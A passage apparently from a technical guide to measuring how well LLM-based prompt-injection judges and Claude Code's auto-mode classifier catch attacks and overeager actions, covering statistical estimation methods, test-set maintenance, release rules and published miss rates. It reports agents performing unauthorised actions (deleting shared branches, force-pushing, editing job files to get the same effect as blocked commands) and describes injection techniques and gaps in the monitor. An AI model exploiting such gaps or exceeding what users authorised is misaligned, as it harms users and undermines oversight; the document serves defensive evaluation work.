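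One remedy for dependence is to use a random sample as one of the two sources, because random selection is unrelated to how easily the judge detects an attack. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) uses such a sample, called an "anchor stream", to correct less representative records of disease cases. But a random sample of 3,000 from the million emails would contain only 0.3 attacks on average, so there would again be too few labeled attacks.

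Adding more detectors is another option. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) estimated the error rates of antivirus programs from their verdicts alone. It put Kaspersky's false-positive rate at 18.7% when it used 47 programs, but at 5.8% when it used only four popular ones. The study treats the figure from all 47 as the truth and recommends using as many detectors as possible. Few developers could run 47 injection detectors, and if most of the detectors had been trained on the same public attacks, they might agree and still be wrong.

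Capture-recapture has been applied to aircraft surveys, disease and malware. Before using it on injections, a developer should use labelled attacks to check whether the second detector catches attacks the judge missed as often as attacks the judge caught.

### Planting known injections

A developer can make up for the shortage of attacks by adding some. Software copies a random sample of recent emails to an isolated system, inserts a known injection into each copy, and runs the copies through the judge with the same prompt, threshold and formatting as in production. No user or working assistant receives the copies. The fraction of planted attacks that the judge detects is its planted recall.

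With 300 planted attacks, the developer can estimate this about as precisely as on any labelled set of 300, however rare real attacks are. The test also covers the current mix of newsletters, invoices and long threads. It can reveal faults in the application, such as a change that cuts off the end of long emails before the judge sees them. The emails are private, so the developer needs permission to use them and should delete the copies afterwards.

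Planted recall can also give an estimate of all the attacks in the traffic, if people have reviewed the flagged emails:

total attacks = confirmed attacks flagged / planted recall

If 80 attacks are confirmed and the judge's recall on planted attacks is 80%, the estimated total is 100. This assumes that the judge catches real attacks as often as planted ones, which it may not. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a defence for a standard that connects agents to tools. One configuration caught 86.2% of attacks in their original form, 97.0% of transformed ones and 99.9% of synthetic ones. With 80 confirmed attacks, the synthetic rate would imply almost no misses, while the rate for original attacks would imply about 13.

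The audit used a fixed collection of examples, so it is only indirect evidence about planting attacks in live traffic, but it suggests that attacks written for a test can be much easier to catch than other attacks. A developer could instead plant attacks found by red-teamers and attacks from confirmed incidents. The developer still couldn't use planted attacks to measure how often the judge misses a type of attack they have never seen.

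### Correcting the flag rate

Some teams don't have time to review what the judge flags, and know only how often it flags something. The 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, shows that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gives a correction. If *p* is the share of emails flagged, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

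share of attacks = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The numerator removes the flags expected from false alarms, and the denominator allows for missed attacks. Suppose a judge with 80% recall flags 0.5% of emails. The answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Implied share of attacks | Attacks per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 0.4% | 0.13% | 1,300 |
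| 0.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6% | below zero | impossible |

A developer is unlikely to know the false-positive rate that precisely. If the judge flagged 12 of 3,000 harmless emails in a test, the measured rate is 0.4%, but the 95% interval is 0.23% to 0.70%. The corrected number of attacks could then be from zero to about 3,400 per million. Bristol Vaccine Centre, in its software documentation, gives the same warning about flag rates below the false-positive rate and adds that exact error rates are very hard to obtain.

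In the original example, with only 100 attacks, the judge flagged 0.408% of emails and had a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If the true false-positive rate were just 0.008 percentage points higher, the estimated number of attacks would fall to zero. To measure the rate that precisely, a team would have to label about 2.4 million harmless emails, which is more than all the traffic in the example.

The false-positive rate can also differ between the test set and live traffic. In the audit of the layered defence, it was 19.9% on harmless texts in their original form and 3.2% on those placed in a wrapper. To account for such differences, Dobi and colleagues estimate their labeller's error rates on a random subset of the same daily sample.

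Even when the correction works, it estimates only the share of attacks, and the developer has to supply the judge's recall from another source to use it.

### Recent work on correcting LLM judges

Researchers who use LLMs to grade other models' answers have revived this correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the flag rate. It also shows how to divide a labelling budget between the two kinds of example. For the judge that flags 0.5% of emails, a rough application of this rule gives about 28 harmless emails per attack, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

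Lee and colleagues also work out when correcting a judge's verdicts gives a less variable estimate than having people label a random sample. Correction works best when the two possible answers are about equally common. With an attack rate of one in 10,000 and 80% recall, it gives the less variable estimate only if the judge's false-positive rate is below about 0.005%. The judge in the example has a rate eighty times higher, so the team would get a less variable estimate of the attack rate by ignoring its verdicts and labelling random emails.

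In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns about using the same error rates for different models. The correction divides by *J*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, so a small *J* magnifies any mistake in those rates. In one test on biology questions, the correction ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking that *J* is large and similar across whatever is being compared.

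The email judge's *J* of about 0.8 is large enough to pass the check, but the corrected estimate is still fragile because attacks are so rare. Comparisons between months could also be misleading. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 0.5% because a supplier changed its newsletter, and the developer kept using the old rate, the corrected estimate would be too high by about 1,260 attacks per million emails.

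### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts on all the traffic with people's labels on a small sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how accurate the predictions are. The simplest version is:

share of attacks = share flagged in all traffic + average of (label − verdict) in the sample

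Labels and verdicts are 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless email, so each false alarm in the sample lowers the estimate and each miss raises it.

The labelled emails have to be a random sample of the traffic. The example calibration set from an earlier section isn't one, since it had 1,000 attacks and 3,000 harmless emails. The judge would miss about 200 of those attacks and raise about 12 false alarms, so the average correction would be 188/4,000, or 4.7%. Adding this to the live flag rate would give about 51,000 attacks per million emails instead of the actual 100. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias, because it stays valid when the share of attacks changes, as long as recall and the false-positive rate don't. That condition may also fail in live traffic, since attackers who change their methods can lower recall.

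*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two methods when the sample is random. But it does poorly when attacks are very rare. A random sample of 3,000 emails contains about 12 false alarms, give or take three or four. That variation alone, scaled up to the million emails, produces a standard error of about 1,150 attacks. Using only the 3,000 labels gives a standard error of about 180.

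A refined version multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight *λ* (lambda):

share of attacks = average label in the sample + *λ* × (share flagged in all traffic − share flagged in the sample)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed *λ* leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a good choice makes it at least as precise as the labels alone. In the email example, the best *λ* is about 0.02 and reduces the standard error by less than 1%. A developer who chose *λ* from the sample would usually gain nothing, because 74% of such samples contain no attacks, and in those samples the best *λ* and the number of attacks would both appear to be zero.

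The method would help much more if the judge raised far fewer false alarms or attacks were more common. Lee, Fiedler, Chen, Lu and their colleagues all study the grading of model answers, where both outcomes are usually common, so their results don't show that either correction works for prompt injection.

### What each method can estimate

In the example, without assumptions about the detectors, recall could be anywhere from about 7% to 87%. The upper limit comes from the 12 confirmed misses, and the lower limit comes from labeling 3,000 randomly sampled items without finding a miss. Capture-recapture and planted injections can narrow that range, but only by assuming that the judge handles unseen attacks much like known ones. A developer who publishes a live recall figure should state that assumption next to it.

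| Method | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate | Where the evidence above comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on passed emails | An upper limit on misses | Recall, unless misses are common or the sample is huge | Social media posts |
| Weighted sampling | Misses among suspicious emails, and all misses on average | A tight limit on misses with low scores | Social media posts; image and data classifiers |
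| Review of a second detector's flags | A minimum number of misses, so a maximum recall | Attacks that both detectors miss | Arithmetic only |
| Review after harm | Specific attacks that worked and that somebody noticed | Failed or unnoticed attacks | User reports on social media |
| Capture-recapture | Total attacks and recall, if the detectors' finds are independent | Attacks that neither detector can recognise | Aerial surveys, disease and software faults |
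| Planted injections | Recall on known attacks in current traffic | Recall on unfamiliar attacks | Prompt injection, but on a fixed set of examples |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | The share of attacks, if the error rates are known precisely | Recall, or the number of very rare attacks | Disease screening and LLM grading |
| Prediction-powered inference | The share of attacks, from a random labelled sample | Rare misses that the sample does not contain | Scientific data and LLM grading |

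## Keeping the set current

A calibration set contains the kinds of attacks and emails that existed when the developer built it. A judge with 95% recall on last year's set may miss far more than 5% of this year's attacks, and running the old test again won't reveal this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot of data cannot show drift, however researchers split it.

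### Why a set ages

Attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) measured how this affects a jailbreak detector, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless chatbot prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data and did not update it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

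An email judge could become outdated faster or slower than that. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector, and they simulated much of the timeline. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 prompts on a sharing website, sampled according to each prompt's popularity on a given day. The email contest described earlier is more relevant evidence. Its judge's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5% between the two phases, but participants faced stronger defences in the second phase, and that may explain the rise better than the passage of time.

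When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts, it missed only 0.3% of the jailbreaks. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. On two kinds of automated attack that were not in the data, the retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful output. A developer can't use a judge's own verdicts to measure its recall, because a judge that labels its own test set will label every miss as harmless.

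The application changes too. If the assistant starts reading calendar invitations or attachments, a set of plain emails no longer covers everything the judge reads. False alarms may also become more common, since a detector that rarely flags emails may often flag harmless tool outputs, as an earlier section showed.

The judge's model can also change. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had several versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 papers. With a prompt stating that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Across several changes to the instructions and software, the gap in acceptance rate between old and new versions stayed between 43 and 79 percentage points, while no single model's rate moved by more than 25 points.

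Newer versions of a judge model are not consistently stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, and the new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, one of two successive updates to Claude Sonnet raised its agreement with human graders and the other lowered it. Neither study covers prompt injection, but their results are a good reason not to reuse one model version's threshold for the next.

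Published examples can enter a model's training data and make a test too easy. Zhang and Yang found that the new Qwen could identify 29% of the proposals by title, compared with 12% for the old one, but they could not show that this recognition changed the scores. A developer can look for this problem in an attack set by comparing a judge's recall on published attacks with its recall on unpublished ones of the same type.

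### The maintenance cycle

A developer could repeat these steps every month:

1. Collect confirmed misses and wrongful blocks from traffic reviews, user reports and red-teaming, and note the date of each.
2. Verify and label them under the same rule as the original set.
3. Remove near-duplicates, comparing the new examples with the existing set as well as with one another.
4. Assign each group of related examples at random to the tuning part or the held-out part, before anyone uses it to edit the prompt.
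5. Run the judge on the tuning part, edit the prompt if necessary, and reset the threshold.
6. Run the current and new versions on the held-out part.
7. Record the model version, prompt, threshold, temperature, version of the set and results.

Verifying attacks can take a lot of work when software generates them. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a talk about a classifier that its developers keep retraining, mentions that false positives among machine-generated findings are difficult to sort out.

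The fourth step matters because an attack is no longer held out once a developer has used it to fix the judge's prompt. Suppose the judge misses 20 of 200 held-out attacks, a recall of 90%. The developer reads the misses and adds a few sentences to the prompt, and the new version catches 15 of the 20. Measured recall rises to 97.5%, but the new version might still miss 18 of 200 fresh attacks of the same kinds, a recall of 91%.

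The developer has to replace all 200 attacks in the held-out part. Moving only the 20 misses to the tuning part doesn't solve the problem, because the original judge caught all of the remaining 180. The repaired misses are still useful as regression tests, which check whether an old failure has come back, but they should not count towards recall.

The held-out part also needs new attacks that the judge caught. If a developer adds 50 misses to a set of 1,000 attacks on which the judge has 95% recall, recall drops to 90.5% even though neither the judge nor the attackers have changed. Similarly, if the only harmless emails the developer adds are ones the judge wrongly blocked, the false-positive rate is inflated. To avoid this, the developer can add random samples of everything the red team tried and of recent harmless emails.

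Hard cases alone may also be poor tuning data. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on only the half of the data it was least certain about, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly worse than with no retraining.

### A frozen core and a rotating part

If the held-out part changes every month, a developer can't tell whether a change in recall comes from the judge or from the attacks. One solution is to divide it into a frozen core, which stays the same, and a rotating part that contains only recent examples. The developer then runs both the old and new versions of the judge on everything. The results might look like this:

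| | Frozen core | January–March attacks | April–June attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 95% | 93% | 84% |
| Version 2 | 95% | 96% | 91% |

Version 2 is better than version 1 on both sets of recent attacks, but a developer who tested each version only on the attacks of its own quarter would see recall fall from 93% to 91% and might think version 2 was worse. The attacks became harder, as version 1's drop from 93% to 84% shows. A developer who tested only on the core would have missed both changes.

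This comparison requires a working copy of version 1. If a provider is about to withdraw the underlying model, the developer should first run version 1 on the latest attacks.

The dates of the examples also matter. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes temporal bias, in which a detector's training data includes examples from after the test data. The same problem arises when a developer edits the judge's prompt after reading attacks from June, then tests it on attacks from March. The developer would learn little from a good result about how well the judge will detect attacks in July.

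The frozen core also becomes a less reliable test with use. Each time a developer picks the version of the judge that does best on it, the choice favours versions that happen to suit those attacks. The developer should therefore run the core only on release-ready versions, keep it unpublished, and check that the model's provider doesn't train on the inputs. When the core needs replacing, the developer can run one version of the judge on both the old and new cores to relate earlier results to later ones.

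### Finding new attacks automatically

Keeping the rotating part up to date requires finding new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for testing its browser agent. OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, with reinforcement learning that rewards successful attempts. Before settling on an injection, the attacker tries it in a simulator that shows how the agent reasons and acts. In one case, it wrote an email that led the agent to send a resignation letter on behalf of the user, who had asked for an out-of-office reply.

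OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on these attacks, prioritising those that currently succeed. It says the attacker found strategies absent from its human red-teaming and from outside reports, but gives no success rates before and after the training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tests defences first with non-adaptive attacks and then with adaptive ones. It also uses adaptive attacks to evaluate Gemini 2.5 after adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacks.

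An automated attacker can also find attacks that no real person could carry out. *GPT-Red* (2026) warns that it may cheat by editing parts of the test that a real attacker could not reach. Developers should discard these attacks when verifying the examples.

Keeping only the attacks that get past the current version of a judge also biases comparisons with a new version. Suppose each version misses 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent. If the red team keeps 50 attacks that get past the current version, the new one will catch about 45 of them and look far better, although it is no better overall. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a related warning about its own injection tests, because the company that ran them had trained its attacker against Claude models. For a fair comparison, the developer should keep every attempt or attack both versions equally.

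### When thousands of attacks are mostly repeats

A large collection of successful attacks may contain only a few techniques. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects agents trained to resist injections. It started with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both language models trained to write successful injections. Each tool attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%.

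The team then trained copies of each model on each tool's successful attacks. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate recorded correct actions. They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attack methods absent from training. Two of these methods could revise an injection over roughly 250 attempts.

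The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked. A task counts as hijacked if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last row is for the team's own tool, which gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that its earlier attacks don't explain.

| Attack tool | Attacks collected, Qwen | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after fine-tuning | Attacks collected, Llama | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after fine-tuning |
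|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 | 6 | 1,671 | 10 | 6 |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 | 5 | 1,783 | 11 | 8 |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 8 | 1 | 2,112 | 4 | 2 |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer, but agents trained on PISmith's attacks were easier to hijack than those trained on RL-Hammer's in three of four comparisons (Zorz, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Help Net Security, November 2026). Only one of the gaps is larger than two tasks, so the pattern is weaker than the count suggests. Zorz also notes that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the hijacking rates describe known weak spots.

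PIPETTE's results are more consistent. It collected the most attacks from both models, and the agents it produced were the hardest to hijack in all four comparisons, so a large collection does no harm in itself.

He and colleagues think the two older tools kept reusing a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring techniques. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection.

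RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. He et al. have not checked the grades against human judgements, and they don't claim that repetition is the only reason for the difference in robustness.

The experiment was about training agents, but repeated attacks would distort a calibration set too. Removing near-duplicates by wording isn't enough, because a tool can make the same technique look new. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's developers found that it satisfied a reward for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A developer can instead group attacks by technique, limit the number from each group, and report how many techniques the set covers. *AutoPI* (2026) describes another automated attacker and reports the diversity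 of that attacker's techniques as a separate result. It also says that Google rewards new techniques when testing Gemini 4 but has not published how many techniques its testing covers.

### Telling an improvement from noise

Suppose the two judges compared earlier, which missed 30 and 18 of 300 attacks, are the current and new versions of the email judge. Attacks that both versions caught or both missed don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the discordant cases, where one version caught the attack and the other missed it. If the versions are equally good, each discordant case is equally likely to favour either one.

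If there are *n* discordant cases and the less successful version wins *k* of them, the p-value is:

*p* = 2 × (probability of at most *k* heads in *n* fair coin tosses)

When *k* is exactly half of *n*, *p* is 1. A small *p* means that such an uneven split would be unusual if the versions were equally good. The result depends on how many attacks both versions missed:

| Missed by both | Caught only by the new version | Caught only by the current version | *p* |
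|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 3 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 22 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 30 | 18 | 0.11 |

Recall rises from 90% to 94% in every row, but only the first row is strong evidence of an improvement. In the last row, the new version catches 30 attacks that the current version missed but misses 18 that the current version caught, so the net gain of 12 could easily be chance.

A large change can show up even in a small set. In the peer-review comparison, Opus 5.5 gave 19 of the 24 papers a worse verdict than Opus 4.6 did, and gave none a better one. A split that uneven would occur by chance about four times in a million. The largest gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith was smaller, at 11 hijacked tasks against 19. Its *p*-value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.20, depending on how many tasks both hijacked.

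The test assumes the attacks are independent. If the set contains many variants of the same template, the developer should use one variant of each template or resample whole groups of variants, as described earlier.

### A release rule with numbers

It is better to set a release rule before seeing a new version's results, because a developer who decides afterward may find a reason to excuse bad ones. SecWest describes a simple rule in which a new model ships only if recall holds and false positives stay within a set limit. To apply it, the developer has to decide how much recall may fall and how many false positives are acceptable.

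McNemar's test is not enough for this, because a small test can fail to detect a real loss. The developer also needs a confidence interval for the change in recall. If the new version gains *g* attacks and loses *l* out of *N*, the approximate 95% interval is:

(*g* − *l*)/*N* ± 1.96√(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*N*)/*N*

Suppose the email judge has a held-out set with 600 core attacks, 200 recent attacks and 3,000 ordinary harmless emails. The developer might release a new version only if it meets all of these conditions:

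- On the core attacks, the lower end of the interval is above −2 percentage points.
- On the recent attacks, the lower end is above −5 points.
- No attack type with at least 100 core examples shows a fall in recall with *p* below 0.05.
- The new version flags at most 19 of the 3,000 harmless emails, which keeps the upper end of the Wilson interval below 1%.
- It catches every regression test based on an attack that caused real harm.

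An email without a usable verdict counts as a miss if it is an attack and as a false alarm if it is harmless.

If a new version detects 4 core attacks that the old one missed and misses 6 that the old one detected, the interval for the change in recall runs from −1.4 to +0.7 points, and the version meets the first condition. If it gains 12 and loses 20, McNemar's test gives a *p* of 0.22, which isn't clear evidence that recall fell. But the interval runs from −3.2 to +0.5 points, so recall could have fallen by more than the rule allows, and the developer should not release the version. These limits are examples. An assistant that can send money would need stricter limits, and probably more attacks to test them.

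### When to repeat the full test

The monthly cycle may be too slow if something important changes. A developer should run the full test again when:

- the provider changes or replaces the judge's underlying model
- someone changes the judge's prompt, threshold, temperature or answer format
- the assistant gains a tool, or starts reading a new type of document or a new language
- the application changes how it splits, shortens or formats text before the judge reads it
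- an attack succeeds with a technique that the set doesn't contain
- the judge's prompt or the frozen core leaks
- the share of emails flagged changes by more than chance would explain
- three months have passed since the last full test

When the assistant's own model changes, the developer doesn't need to fully retest the judge, but should rerun the attacks the judge missed to see how many now work.

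When traffic is heavy, even a small rise in the flag rate can be a useful warning. With a million emails a week, a rise from 0.40% to 0.45% is far too large to be chance, though a harmless new newsletter could have caused it.

Some model changes happen without notice. *LLM Judges as Raters* used a hosting platform whose operator can change which model a name refers to. To detect such a change, the developer can run the judge weekly on a small fixed set of emails, including some that score close to the threshold. Running the same version twice on these emails shows how many verdicts change by chance.

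Zhang and Yang propose a check that uses about 200 calls when the underlying model changes. If the scores pile up on one value, they recommend not using the new model. If the order of the scores has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old model. If the scores have mostly shifted up or down together, recalibration may be enough.

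A small check can understate the problem, however. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two models put proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off in 12.5% of cases in the small set, but 33% in a larger one. Recalibration reduced the 33% to 19%. Many verdicts may therefore still differ after recalibration, and the developer needs the full test to find out whether those changes include more missed attacks.

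## Claude Code's auto mode and its different miss rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user to approve most of these actions, but in auto mode a language model reviews them instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14.

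In published tests, auto mode missed between 5.7% and 81% of dangerous actions, and in another test no attack succeeded. These results are compatible because the tests used different actions and did not all measure the same thing.

### A probe and a classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with two parts. The first is a probe that scans the results from the agent's tools, such as web pages and file contents, for injected instructions. If something looks suspicious, the agent still reads it, but the probe adds a warning to distrust that content and keep to what the user asked for. The second part is a classifier, an LLM judge that approves or blocks the agent's actions before they run.

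Most of the published figures describe the classifier and cover dangerous actions, whatever caused them. None measures the probe's recall on injections.

Anthropic built the classifier mainly to catch an agent that misunderstands a situation or is overeager, meaning that it goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) also tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier judges the action and not the reason for it, so it can also stop an action that an injection caused, but like any judge of actions it would miss the pancake recipe.

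The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Software removes the tool results, so text injected into a web page can't reach the classifier directly, and it removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad action. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still check the proposed command against the user's messages, which never asked for it. However, the classifier can't check facts that appear only in tool results, such as who owns a job on a shared cluster.

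Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows file reads and searches. It also allows edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside that folder go to the classifier, unless the user has already set a rule for them.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the action, the model processes the same input again, writes out its reasoning and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

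### The published figures

The table includes *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), and tests that two outside companies, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, ran with or for Anthropic. The last row comes from Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5, as cited in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

| Test | Dangerous actions or attacks | Missed or succeeded | False-positive rate |
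|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | As above |
| Anthropic: planted commands, auto mode | 1,053 | 11.0% (116) | Not reported |
| Anthropic: the same commands, human testers | 1,053 | 86.4% (910) | Not reported |
| Apollo Research: synthetic attacks | Number not reported | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |
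| Ji and colleagues: all unsafe actions | 142 | 81.0% (115) | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues: only actions the classifier judged | 91 | 70.3% (64) | 31.9% of 69 |
| Trajectory Labs: injections against the whole system | 720 attempts in 72 scenarios | 0% | Not reported |
| Opus 5 report: injections against the whole system | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | Not reported |

### What the reasoning stage trades away

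On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, or about 850. The reasoning stage cut this to 0.4%, or about 40. But it also approved some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on the synthetic attempts to send data outside, and from 6.6% to 17% on the real overeager actions.

The reasoning stage therefore overturned about 95% of the false alarms, but also 4% of the correct blocks in the synthetic set and 11% in the overeager set. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous overeager actions. The filter alone would stop about nine of them and block 850 harmless calls. With the reasoning stage, auto mode would stop about eight and block 40 harmless calls. Many developers would accept that trade, though perhaps not on a system where one missed action could delete a customer database.

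Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

An action caused by an injection may be easier to catch, because the user will often have said nothing that resembles consent. The classifier missed fewer of the synthetic attempts, which are closer to what an attacker might want. But because those attempts were generated, they don't show how well it would do against a person who designs an injection to fit the user's task.

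The 17% is also imprecise. If it means 9 of 52 actions, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. The fast filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of actions out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but that would not make up for the small number of actions.

The 17% miss rate could be too low because of how Anthropic collected and used the 52 actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast filter and to compare versions of the classifier that saw more or less of the conversation, so it was not a held-out set.

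The denominator of the false-positive rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and other actions that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among calls the classifier judges is higher than 0.4%.

A single miss rate also doesn't account for retries. With a 17% miss rate, at least one of three independent attempts would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer path after a block and not to work around it, so real retries may be less dangerous than this calculation suggests.

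### Auto mode and human reviewers

For its August post, Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task and approved or refused the agent's actions. One of the permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the dangerous command did not run it.

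| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands and the testers refused 13.6%. Together they would have stopped only 89.6% (943 commands), because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This suggests that fatigue or habit explains part of the result. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code. Somebody who carefully checks a few commands on an important server could do much better, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

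The gap is so large that auto mode was almost certainly better than these testers at catching dangerous commands. Its 11.0% miss rate is less certain than a sample of 1,053 commands would suggest, because Anthropic does not report how many of those commands were distinct. The study also includes no false-positive rate for auto mode or the testers.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

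Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages aren't miss rates, because they don't show how many dangerous actions auto mode stopped. Users may also have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, which could account for some of the gap.

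### When the limits of a request are unclear

Ji and colleagues deliberately tested auto mode on the kind of request that leads to overeager actions. They wrote 128 requests for maintenance work, such as deleting old branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up an old job for a certain ticket, while the simulated system also held similar jobs the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study did not include prompt injections.

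Each request came with a fixed list of the items the agent could change, based on the ticket, owner and environment. An action was unsafe if it affected anything else. This applies a version of the conflict rule described earlier to actions instead of texts. Claude Opus compared each of the agent's 253 state-changing actions with the list, and a person independently checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44.

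Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But a similar rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. Ji and colleagues think this matters little, because the disputes they found did not involve actions on unauthorised items.

Of the 142 unsafe actions, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%, accounting for some actions coming from the same request). But 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. When the agent could not find the command it needed, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary edit, even though it had the same effect as running the command.

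Counting only the actions it judged, the classifier missed 64 of 91, or 70.3%. The unchecked file edits therefore explain only about 11 percentage points of the 64-point gap between this study's overall miss rate and Anthropic's 17%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the difficulty of the cases. The permitted and forbidden items had similar names, and the classifier could not see the tool results that might have distinguished them. It seemed to react to the scale of an action more than to whether the user had authorised it. 94.4% of unsafe actions got through when the request named a single item, and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues warn that the mix of tasks partly explains this trend.

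That mix also affects the overall miss rate. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode missed 78 of those 84. Without that task, the rate would be 64% (37 of 58).

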